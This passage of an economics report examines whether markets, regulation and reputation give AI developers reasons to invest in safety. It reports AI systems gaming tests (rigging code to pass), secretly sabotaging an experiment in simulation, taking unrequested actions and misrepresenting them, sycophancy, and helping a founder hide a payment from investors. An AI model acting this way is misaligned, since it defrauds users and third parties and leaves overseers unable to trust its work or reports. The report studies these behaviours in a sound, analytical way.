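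OpenAI used to have a similar arrangement. It capped its investors' profits, and anything above the caps belonged to its nonprofit parent. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the company dropped the caps when it reorganized in October 2025. The nonprofit received a 26% stake, with a right to more shares if the shares' value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain, which had objected to OpenAI's original plan, worries that this condition gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

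### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

Askell and colleagues also cite a promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The promise concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

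OpenAI's promise is meant to change a rival's payoffs. A careful leader that believes the promise has less to fear from taking its time, because OpenAI will not use the delay to overtake it. But the leader would still have to worry about every other competitor. OpenAI also left the details to case-by-case agreements, so a rival could not be sure of qualifying.

The promise formally survived the 2025 reorganization. Delaware News (2025) lists the use of the Charter's principles among the commitments that Delaware's attorney general obtained before agreeing not to object. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain considered this a renewal of the promise, but added that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were part of the certificate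 of incorporation, which it is not.

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive set out five principles for the company's work in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) pointed out that they no longer include the promise in OpenAI's Charter to step aside for a safer rival. Altman expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In a policy agenda published in June, OpenAI (2026) stated that these five principles guide its work. The Charter was still on the company's website that month, promise included, but a rival deciding how much time to spend on safety would be unwise to count on that promise.

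### Limits of the game

Askell and colleagues admit that their game is too simple in several ways. One is that companies can invest more or less in safety, rather than only cooperate or defect, so a threshold such as 0.75 is an illustration, not a prediction. The factors should usually still work in the same direction, because a company that loses more by cutting corners has a reason to cut fewer. Having more than two options also lets rivals build trust in small steps, but it lets them reduce safety in steps so small that others may not notice.

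In the game, every defection is also deliberate. In reality, a company may spend too little on safety because it does not foresee the consequences. The threat of a fine will do little to deter a company that believes it is already being careful, so better information about risks becomes more important. Rivals might also mistake an honest error for a betrayal and cut their own spending in response. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness, which can stop a single mistake from starting a cycle of distrust.

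A more damaging assumption is that each company knows exactly what the other is doing. Repeated dealings help only if a company can tell how careful its rival has been, and a vague agreement can leave unclear what counts as a defection. If companies cannot check on each other, they may have to rely on changes in the payoffs that make cooperation worthwhile even with little trust.

The number of companies also matters, though Askell and colleagues leave it for later research. Suppose a company does better by cooperating only if *p* is above 0.75, and a single defector is enough to make cooperation fail. A company with one rival will cooperate if it thinks that rival has a 90% chance of cooperating. If it has three rivals and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of cooperating, the chance that all three cooperate is about 73%, so it will defect.

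## Customer demand for safe AI

Customers can make safety profitable, but only if they notice that one AI product is safer than another and pay more for the safer one or switch to it.

Suppose a safety measure costs a company $10 million a year, and the company has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. If all of them noticed the improvement and would pay another $1 a month for it, the measure would bring in $12 million a year, more than it costs. If only half would, it would bring in $6 million and lose money. A subscriber who switches from a rival because of the measure brings in $240 a year, compared with $12 from an existing subscriber who pays the higher price, so about 42,000 new subscribers would cover the cost if they were cheap to serve.

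### The case that alignment sells

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend, so a misaligned model is often a bad product. In *Alignment is not solved*, a post from January 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic recalls that his company's Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases". It would rig its code to pass a test instead of making the program work. Customers who pay for working software lose money when this happens. They can often tell, because the program breaks, and they have a good reason to switch to a model that writes working code.

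Trustworthiness should be worth more as customers hand longer tasks to AI agents and check fewer of the steps. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) simulated an AI company whose research agent had objected to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, while ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use and do not rank the models, but no company would knowingly buy an assistant that sabotages its work.

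Rinehart thinks competition has already had this effect. He draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that people often learn which measures make them safer only by trying them. Each time a company releases, tests and corrects a model, it learns things that make the next correction easier, and it gives up that learning if it stops.

Rinehart's evidence is a fall in misalignment scores during 2025, as measured by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. When Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, it tested 14 leading models on 111 scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 0.15 for misaligned behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and the older GPT-4o scored between 0.42 and 0.44. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) covered 181 scenarios and newer models, which again did better than their predecessors on most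 measures. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI served as judges, so the result probably doesn't just reflect Anthropic's preferences.

The trend is therefore real, but Anthropic called the first results "very provisional", and the absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios are likely to elicit misbehavior. Some models also detect that they are being tested and behave better. Leike thinks this explains only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models, and he does not vouch for other companies' models. He adds that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do.

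Progress has also been less steady since then. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was about level with Opus 4.5 on overall misaligned behaviour. In July, it described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date, but in September its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported a slight regression from Opus 5. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A good audit score is evidence about everyday misbehaviour, but Anthropic evidently does not think it settles the question of catastrophic risk.

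None of these documents credits competition with the improvement. Leike attributes much of it to simple changes in training data, which he says worked better than he had expected a year earlier. Rivalry may have pushed companies to make such changes sooner, but Anthropic might have made them anyway. xAI is an awkward case for Rinehart, who calls it "a different story altogether". It competes for many of the same customers, yet in the Petri 2.0 audit its Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and misrepresenting them when questioned. If customers reliably punished deception, xAI would have had as much reason as anyone to fix this.

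### The race to the top

Anthropic has long argued that a careful company at the front of the industry can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices to avoid looking worse. If companies buy Claude because it is safer, OpenAI and Google have to catch up on safety. Anthropic can also help them do so. It released its tool Petri as free, open-source software and presents it as part of an effort to develop alignment methods for all AI developers.

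Some events in 2025 fit this account. Leike judged OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be about as well aligned as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out around the same time. But the companies read the same research and had suffered similar embarrassing failures, so they could have improved together without any one of them prompting the others.

Rohin Shah leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he said that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. Safety is one of them, and a change that improves it can unexpectedly disrupt the others. Before any launch, the company checks whether the model will help someone write a suicide note or incite violence, and it will hold the model back if the results are bad enough. But Shah said that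 DeepMind "didn't really need to spend" the money that goes to its AGI safety team.

If customers demanded that team's research, DeepMind would have had to spend the money. Shah meant the remark as evidence that the company cares about safety, and it probably is. It is also evidence that customers pay to prevent visible harm today but not for research on more distant and catastrophic risks.

In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI pointed out that leading developers now work in several countries and that people are only as safe as the least safe model (Gleave, 2025). He therefore wants researchers to invent safety techniques so effective that they become competitive advantages, which even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt. This approach can work only for techniques that improve what the buyer gets. Developers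 will still need some other reason to adopt a technique that protects people other than the buyer but makes the model slower or more restrictive.

### Buyers who cannot tell which model is safe

In Shavell's model, the market gives companies no reason to provide safety that buyers cannot see. The economist George Akerlof had described a worse outcome in 1970, in which hidden differences in quality drive better products out of the market. His example was used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" and the buyer doesn't.

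Suppose half the AI models on sale are safe. A safe model costs $80 to supply and is worth $100 to a buyer, and an unsafe one costs $30 and is worth $40. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay no more than the average value of $70. Suppliers of safe models cannot cover their costs at that price, so they withdraw. Buyers then realize that only unsafe models are left and pay at most $40. No safe models are sold, even though both buyer and supplier would gain from a sale at $90. The market for safe models survives in this example only if at least two thirds of all models are safe, which brings the average value up to $80.

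AI buyers can learn about quality by trying several models, reading reviews and noticing wrong answers. Rare failures are harder to detect, because a model that goes badly wrong once in a million tasks looks perfect in a month's trial. New products are also hard to judge. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) predicts that AI agents will sell more slowly and at lower prices while the public has little experience of them.

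Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose among AI systems when some are low-quality "lemons". Over ten rounds, participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems. One group was told nothing about the systems' quality, and a second saw each system's accuracy score. A third saw both the accuracy score and a score for the quality of the system's data, which affected how well it would handle new cases.

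Without any information about the AI systems, participants used AI too little when low-quality systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little from experience. Seeing only the accuracy score helped participants avoid low-quality systems enough to offset a doubling in the number of such systems. Even with full information, participants delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

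The experiment supports the case for publishing simple safety ratings, but its sellers were simulated and could not go out of business, and quality meant accuracy, not safety. A company that wants to charge more for safety also needs buyers to believe its rating. In theory, good sellers should disclose their quality voluntarily, since buyers will suspect the worst of any that stay silent. Erlei and colleagues point out that in practice sellers often publish flattering benchmarks and leave out the rest. Hygiene grades for restaurants did improve kitchens and shift customers towards cleaner ones, but those grades came from outside inspectors.

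### Buyers who prefer flattery

Customers may also see how a model behaves and prefer the worse behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised users and agreed with them so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off.

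In this case customer satisfaction, which is supposed to reward a company for safety, helped make the product worse. Customers also helped fix the problem, because public complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the update. They were less helpful to safety that August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many users demanded the old model back. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. When Anthropic tested both models that autumn, GPT-4o scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 for misaligned behaviour. Users of other companies' models become attached to them too. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that about 200 people held in San Francisco for Anthropic's Claude 3.

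Researchers call excessive flattery and agreement sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who talked to a sycophantic model trusted its ability and integrity more. That trust could reward developers for making models more sycophantic, even though sycophancy might make users less inclined to help others and more dependent on AI.

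*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found little sign that the market is moving toward more sycophantic chatbots. In an experiment, 1,500 people made decisions on subjects such as investments and charitable giving, with help from an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or neither. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. The gap was 59 points for the more sycophantic one. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found no rise in sycophancy over time.

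The two studies are compatible. As Conlon and Schwardmann note, the 2025 experiment compared a flattering model with one designed not to flatter. People may prefer moderate flattery to none, and existing models may already flatter about as much as people want. If so, competition would keep sycophancy at its current level, whether or not that level is good for users. In this experiment, the ordinary chatbot's advice did more good than harm, since it made people's answers more accurate on questions with a correct answer. But the decisions were short, and a person in a mental health crisis who talks to a chatbot every night might fare differently.

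### Harm to people who are not the buyer

Even a perfectly informed buyer may not pay to protect others. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that the industry will align AI systems with their owners, who pay for it, but will neglect harm that arises from many systems acting at once. He imagined an economy of automated companies that each serve their own stakeholders well enough to stay competitive, but together gradually leave people with less control. Critch expected companies to release a system once it was reliable enough to give its owner an advantage, a much lower standard than being safe for a world full of such systems.

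Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that Critch's disasters would basically not happen if each system were properly aligned with its owner. By the end of the story, even the shareholders can't collect profits from the companies they nominally own, so the systems have failed them too. Christiano thought people in the story accept poorly aligned systems because those systems are more capable. Better alignment methods would improve that tradeoff, so he considered them valuable even if the problem also involves coordination. Critch answered that the problem is a failure to cooperate *on* alignment, and that solving it requires skill at both cooperation and alignment. They did not settle how much reliability affects when a system is released.

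Christiano's reply supports the view that alignment sells, because it implies that owners have a selfish interest in preventing some catastrophes. But each owner's purchase has little effect on a catastrophe caused by thousands of systems, so each may still choose the more capable product and hope that others are careful. Buyers therefore face the same free-rider problem as developers.

Customer demand can work against safety when the customer is causing the harm and gains from it. In another of their simulations, Lynch and colleagues put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his start-up and had paid himself $35,000 from its account. The model sent 11 investors a notice with a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. When one investor questioned the figure, the model drafted a friendly answer that left out the $35,000 payment, and it later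 removed the payment from a spreadsheet. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes. In a similar run, the same model refused to send the notice. A dishonest founder would pay more for a model that went along with him, while an honest one would probably be happy with either behavior.

### What people will pay

Asking people what they would pay for safety is unreliable, because they don't have to pay the amount they name. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) makes the more general point that what people say they want from AI may differ from what they prefer when they use it. Economists therefore like to use real money. For example, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants bid for the use of an AI tool, and a computer drew a random price. Anyone who bid at least that price bought the tool at that price.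 The best bid was what the tool was worth to the bidder, since a lower bid risked missing a good deal and a higher one risked overpaying. *PRISM-X* (2026) used similar bids to value weekly subscriptions to four AI models.

No published experiment appears to have used this method to measure what people would pay for a model that is less likely to deceive them, harm strangers or contribute to a catastrophe. The closest evidence concerns privacy. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) gave 610 people the chance to use a personalized AI shopping assistant. The assistant improved their earnings, but their data might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which could then charge them more. Participants later bid for a label that would show with perfect accuracy whether future AI systems handled data safely.

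On average, participants bid slightly more for the label than it was worth to them in money, so in this experiment people were willing to pay the full cost of protecting themselves. Their use of the assistant also depended on how precisely the study stated the risk of a leak. When participants knew that the chance was 30%, about half used the assistant, the same as in a comparison group that faced an equally costly random surcharge. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak deterred more of them than the surcharge did. A company can therefore lose customers when its risks are vague, which gives it a reason to measure and publish those risks.

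Real labels may sell less well than the one in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*. The paper acknowledges that its label guaranteed safety, which many real verification labels cannot do, and that earlier studies found people much less willing to pay for privacy. The label also protected only the person who bought it.

Two surveys offer limited evidence about demand for safe AI. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta showed 1,989 Americans descriptions of AI services that varied in price, purpose and other features, and found that better privacy affected how interested people were. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), each step up in people's trust in AI was associated with about 52% higher odds of saying they would pay a monthly fee for an AI service. But among people willing to pay something, trust had no clear effect on the amount. If safety works the same way,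 it will win a company more customers without letting it charge each of them more. However, a persuasive but unsafe model could also earn people's trust.

Business buyers may care more about safety than consumers do, because they have lawyers and security staff, and more to lose. How much extra they pay for safety is largely unknown, because no published study appears to separate its effect on their spending from the effects of performance, price and convenience. The amount depends partly on how model providers and the firms that build on their models divide the cost of safety.

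### Customers and the Pentagon dispute

The best natural test so far came in February 2026. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude and, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if it refused. The label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar government contractors from working with the company. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Hours later, according to Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?*, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

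Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of the American app charts by Saturday 28 February. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) includes estimates from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use.

| United States | Friday 27 February | Saturday 28 February |
|---|---|---|
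| Claude downloads | +37% | +51% |
| Claude daily users | +12% | +5% |
| Claude in-app subscription revenue | +28% | +25% |
| ChatGPT downloads | +14% | −13% |
| ChatGPT daily users | not given | −13% |
| ChatGPT uninstalls | not given | +295% |

*Each figure is the change from the day before.*

These figures make the switch look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so a small share of it switching was enough to raise Claude's user numbers sharply. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell only 2% from the previous week, despite the jump in uninstalls. Organizers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed that more than 700,000 people had pledged to cancel their subscriptions, but Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* could not verify the number. Even if all of them canceled, they would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly one billion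 weekly users, though a larger share of its paying users.

Some of the gain seems to have lasted for at least a month. Epoch AI, a research group, and the polling company Ipsos asked representative samples of American adults which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who named Claude was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. The first two surveys had about 2,000 respondents each and the third about 1,000. The upward trend was barely statistically significant, and would not have been if Epoch AI had corrected for testing ten services at once. The first survey also took place after the dispute had become news, so it is not a clean baseline.

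Data on paying customers cover a longer period. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* used email receipts to follow Americans who were paying for ChatGPT in December 2025. By the end of June, 72.5% of those who also paid for Claude in December were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of those who did not. About a quarter of the 2,439 people who had paid for both kept only Claude, and 5% kept only ChatGPT. YipitData warns that this does not show Claude caused the cancellations. These people had chosen to pay for Claude before the dispute, and they may have liked it better.

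People were also leaving ChatGPT for other reasons. QuitGPT began in early February, before OpenAI's deal. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* mentions advertising in ChatGPT and stronger rivals, and notes that trying an alternative costs almost nothing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that users routinely keep two or three AI assistants. Because switching is so easy, a safer company can win customers quickly, but it can lose them just as quickly to a cheaper or more capable model.

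*Pathways to AGI* takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's safety mission and its commercial success may go together. Surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly threaten people other than the subscriber, so some customers evidently do act on harm to strangers. But this difference was unusually easy for customers to see, because two famous companies made opposite decisions within hours of each other. Few customers will ever hear that one model deceives its users slightly more often than another. The dispute was also about who may use a model and for what, so the surge is weak evidence of demand for testing or alignment research.

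The Pentagon was a customer too. It wanted fewer restrictions, and Anthropic lost its contract for refusing to remove them.

### Safety ratings and sales

If customers strongly rewarded safety, developers with better safety ratings should tend to sell more, but the biggest sellers do not stand out for their ratings. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on their safety practices. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI got a C. In March 2026 ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times larger than Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had nearly the same Petri score in October 2025, so safety as Petri measures it can hardly explain that gap either.

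This comparison is crude. ChatGPT had a long head start, Anthropic sells much of its AI to businesses, and the size of a mobile audience doesn't measure revenue. Claude's capabilities also improved, so its growth in 2026 is not clear evidence that customers rewarded safety. With so few developers and so many differences between them, a correlation in either direction would prove little. A better test would show some buyers a product's safety rating, hide it from others and compare what the two groups bought. No published study appears to have done this with leading AI models.

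## Safety spending between model providers and the firms that use them

Many people use AI through a company that did not build the underlying model. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, train OpenAI's models further on their own legal data and sell the results to lawyers as assistants (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*). If an assistant gives bad advice, the lawyers will probably blame the company that sold it, even if the fault lies in OpenAI's model. Either the seller or OpenAI could pay to prevent such errors, but each would prefer the other to pay.

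In Tsoy's economic model, one provider sells access to its AI to several competing downstream firms, such as travel agencies. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates an access fee with each firm separately. The firms then add whatever safety training they want, using their own data, and finally decide how much to sell.

When a model causes an accident, the downstream firm using it loses customers' goodwill or pays a fine. The provider loses nothing directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because firms will pay a higher fee for a model that saves them money on accidents and training.

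### How much safety the firms want

Tsoy measures safety investment by the amount of data used in safety training, and counts the model's basic safety as 1 unit. Each firm wants its model to reach a total of

*k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))*

Here *b* is the accident cost per sale that more training could remove, starting from the basic model. *β* measures how quickly that cost falls as the data grow. If *β* is 1, doubling the data halves the cost. *A* is how much a firm's profit rises when its cost per sale falls by a dollar, and *λ* is what the firm pays for each unit of data. A firm therefore wants more safety when accidents cost more or training costs less.

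The firm pays only for the part of its safety target that the provider has not already supplied. The provider's data are less relevant to the firm's customers, so each unit counts for less than one of the firm's own. If the provider's 25 units are worth 5 of the firm's, a firm with a target of 26 adds 21.

Suppose *β* is 1 and the provider adds no safety training. Five firms compete, and the substitutability of their products is 0.5, on a scale from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. Tsoy's formulas then give a target about 53% above the level that would maximize the industry's combined profit and about 3% below the level that would maximize "market welfare", which is the industry's profit plus what consumers gain from their purchases.

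The differences come from *A*. If each firm makes 100 million sales a year and one of them cuts its accident costs by a cent per sale, that firm saves $1 million and earns roughly another $170,000 because its rivals respond by selling less. The four rivals together lose about $670,000, so the industry gains only $500,000. Consumers gain $750,000 from lower prices, so market welfare rises by $1.25 million.

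The firm considers only its own gain of $1.17 million. When *β* is 1, the target rises with the square root of the gain. The two percentages come from the square roots of 1.17/0.5 and 1.17/1.25, which are 1.53 and 0.97.

Competition makes these firms invest more in safety than they would if they decided jointly, because part of each firm's gain comes at its rivals' expense. With more than seven firms, their investment would also exceed the level that is best for market welfare. This is the opposite of a race to the bottom, but in Tsoy's model safety training makes a product cheaper to run and never delays its release, so the firms do not have to choose between safety and speed.

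### Why the provider may do too little

The provider's training makes every firm's product safer, so it can be the cheapest way to prevent accidents. But the provider receives only part of what the firms save. By the time it negotiates the fees, it has paid for the training and cannot recover that money by walking away from a deal. The two sides therefore divide what the firm gains from the model without first reimbursing the provider for the training.

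Suppose five firms use a provider's model, and a unit of data costs the provider $1 and a firm $4. The provider's data can replace some of each firm's own, but only by the square root of their amount, so 25 units replace 5 and 100 units replace 10. If the provider went from 25 units to 100, it would spend $75 more, and each firm could save $20 by using 5 fewer units of its own. The firms would save $100 in total, leaving the industry $25 better off. However, a provider that receives half the savings in fees would earn only $50 more, so it stops at 25 units.

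Together, the firms would be willing to pay the missing $25, but each negotiates alone, and any firm that paid extra would also be buying safety for its rivals. Tsoy calls this a collective action problem, and it is the free-rider problem again, this time among the provider's customers.

When the provider underinvests in safety, firms that still do some training of their own make up the difference and reach the same safety target at a higher cost. The underinvestment can make the final products less safe once the firms have stopped training and rely entirely on the provider.

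The type of fee also affects how much a provider invests. A fee for each token (a short piece of text) makes every sale more expensive for the firm, so it sells less. A subscription priced at the provider's running costs plus a fixed sum does not have this effect. In the case with five firms, a provider with half the bargaining power gets 50 cents of every dollar the firms save under a subscription, but only about 43 cents under a token fee, so it invests more under a subscription.

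### Why more competition can mean less safety

More rivals also leave each firm with fewer sales, so it saves less money by cutting its accident costs per sale, and its target falls. The table extends the example to different numbers of firms, assuming a subscription and accident costs that give five firms a target of 26.5.

| Number of firms | Each firm's target | Provider supplies | Each firm adds | Total |
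|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.0 | 2.0 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| 5 | 26.5 | 5.0 | 21.5 | 26.5 |
| 10 | 21.3 | 10.0 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| 20 | 16.3 | 17.5 | 0 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 12.1 | 18.0 | 0 | 18.0 |

*All amounts are in units of a firm's own data. The provider's amounts include the model's basic safety.*

The provider does more of the safety work as the number of firms grows, because it can charge more firms for the same training. With 20 firms, it does all of the work. Additional firms raise the total only slightly, and it stays below 19 however many join.

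With five firms, making the products more alike lowers the firms' target until substitutability reaches about 0.82. Beyond that point the target rises, because a firm with lower costs can take many sales from its rivals.

Qian and colleagues describe a similar effect on quality in a model with one provider and two firms. Lower prices reduce what a firm earns from a better product, so it may do less training. They find that policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers, while policies that strengthen price competition do so only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Quality is broader than safety, but the two overlap when, for example, an assistant invents legal cases.

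### Standards, fines and subsidies

A regulator could require every finished product to reach a minimum level of safety. In the example with five firms, a standard of 20 would change nothing, because the firms already reach 26.5. A standard of 30 would make them train more, but it would also reduce industry profit and market welfare. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard never causes the provider to invest less and may cause it to invest more. However, a very strict standard could make the firms give up on using AI.

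The regulator could instead set a minimum for the provider. If it required 100 units instead of 25, the firms would cut their own training and their products would be as safe as before, but the industry would save the $25 from the earlier example. An audit of the provider's model can therefore save money without improving safety. The products would become safer only if the provider had to supply more than about 700 units, and a requirement that strict might drive it out of the market.

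Fines for accidents raise *b*. If they double the accident costs that training can prevent, the firms' target rises by about 41%, from 26.5 to 37.4. Fines also reduce profits, which could slow the adoption of AI. A fine for accidents that no amount of training can prevent reduces profits without raising the target.

Subsidies encourage safety without reducing profits, but someone has to pay for them. While the firms are still training, a subsidy has to go to them to raise the total, because a subsidy to the provider would mostly replace their training with cheaper training. Halving the firms' data costs would raise the target by 41%. Paying half of the provider's costs would bring it from 25 units to 100, the level that is best for the industry. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies involved could cover part of the cost.

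Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the regulator moves some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, safety investment and profits stay the same, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to underinvest.

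The disagreement depends on what the companies can put in a contract. In Tsoy's version with provider liability, the provider and the firm negotiate over the firm's safety training as well as the fee, so they can agree on the same precautions whoever is liable. If the provider cannot check how carefully the firm trains its model, such an agreement is hard to enforce, and who pays for accidents matters more.

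### When a weak standard backfires

A minimum standard never reduces safety in Tsoy's model, but it can in the earlier model from *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). That model has one provider and one downstream firm, which share a product's revenue in agreed proportions. A safer product earns more, but each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

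Suppose the provider and the firm share the revenue equally. With no regulation, the provider brings safety to 0.25 and the firm raises it to 0.5. Then a regulator requires the firm's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The provider now knows that the firm must make up any shortfall or leave the market, so the provider invests nothing. The firm does all the safety work and stops at 0.49. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the firm's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

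Without the standard, the firm would add 0.25 whatever the provider did, so if the provider cut back, the product would be less safe and both would earn less. The standard removes that penalty for the provider. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in their basic model, whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak standard will reduce safety.

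Requirements for both companies can work much better. If the provider has to reach 0.5 and the firm has to reach 1, the product becomes twice as safe and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have achieved this with a promise, because once the provider had invested, the firm would have earned more by investing less than it had agreed. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

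Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The bargaining seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider and the firm agree on revenue shares before the provider decides how much to invest, so the provider can leave work to the firm and keep the same share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee after the provider has invested. A provider that leaves more work to the firms has a less valuable AI model to sell and must accept a lower fee. That would discourage it from cutting back even under Laufer and colleagues' cost assumptions.

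Tsoy's assumption that each unit of data costs a firm the same provides a second safeguard. Under this assumption, the firm tops up its training to the same target whatever the provider does, so a standard below that target gives the provider no new opportunity to exploit.

Real contracts could resemble either model. A provider has more opportunity to cut back under a long contract with fixed terms than under one it renegotiates with every new AI model. A regulator that does not know which kind of contract is in place can set the standard at or above the level of safety the market already provides, which cannot backfire as long as the companies stay in business. The model isolates one way a company may respond when a regulator constrains another, and Laufer cautioned in Fast Company Middle East that it does not measure the effect of any existing law.

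### Harm and companies outside the model

Tsoy finds that the firms' target comes within 3% of the best level for market welfare, but this measure leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix shows how to include it. If consumers suffer a dollar of uncompensated, preventable harm for each dollar of preventable accident costs that a firm bears, the target with five firms is about 28% too low instead of 3%. Harm to third parties would widen the gap further.

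Counting this harm does not always favour more safety training, because training lowers the firms' costs and so they sell more. If most accidents cannot be prevented, the extra sales could do more harm than the training prevents.

Tsoy also assumes that a firm's training can only add to the provider's. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that it can undo the provider's work. A provider might train its model to refuse to help people acquire chemical weapons, and a downstream developer could override that training. A developer could also make the model more dangerous by accident while making a legitimate improvement. Williams and colleagues therefore expect regulators will have to require providers to guard against such changes, for example by limiting how customers can modify a model. In that case, the provider's minimum standard could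 prevent harm that the firms would never pay to prevent.

The firms' strong incentives also depend on each firm keeping the benefits of its own training. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats companies' efforts to check AI systems as a public good, because they produce tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge that others can use, so each company does too little. Tsoy's assumption probably fits training a chatbot on an agency's private booking records better, while the public-good account fits developing a new test for dangerous behaviour.

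The main model has only one provider. Tsoy argues that several providers would charge lower fees but invest the same amount in safety if switching between them is difficult. The option of using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would have a similar effect on fees. But firms that switched to one would lose the provider's additional training. In the example with 20 firms, where the provider had been doing all the work, the total would fall from 17.5 to 16.3.

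These results all concern everyday errors, not catastrophes, and Tsoy does not estimate any quantity in the formula using data from real companies. The percentages therefore illustrate how the incentives work, but they cannot show whether today's providers and their customers spend enough on safety.

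## Reputation, investors and staff

Besides driving away customers, an accident or a scandal can lead investors to pay less for an AI developer's shares, lenders to charge it more interest, and researchers to work elsewhere. Unlike customers, investors and staff can punish a company for harming people who never bought its products.

The company in the earlier example turns down a $10 million safety measure because most of the benefit goes to other people. If an accident would also cost the company $30 million in lost reputation, the measure pays for itself.

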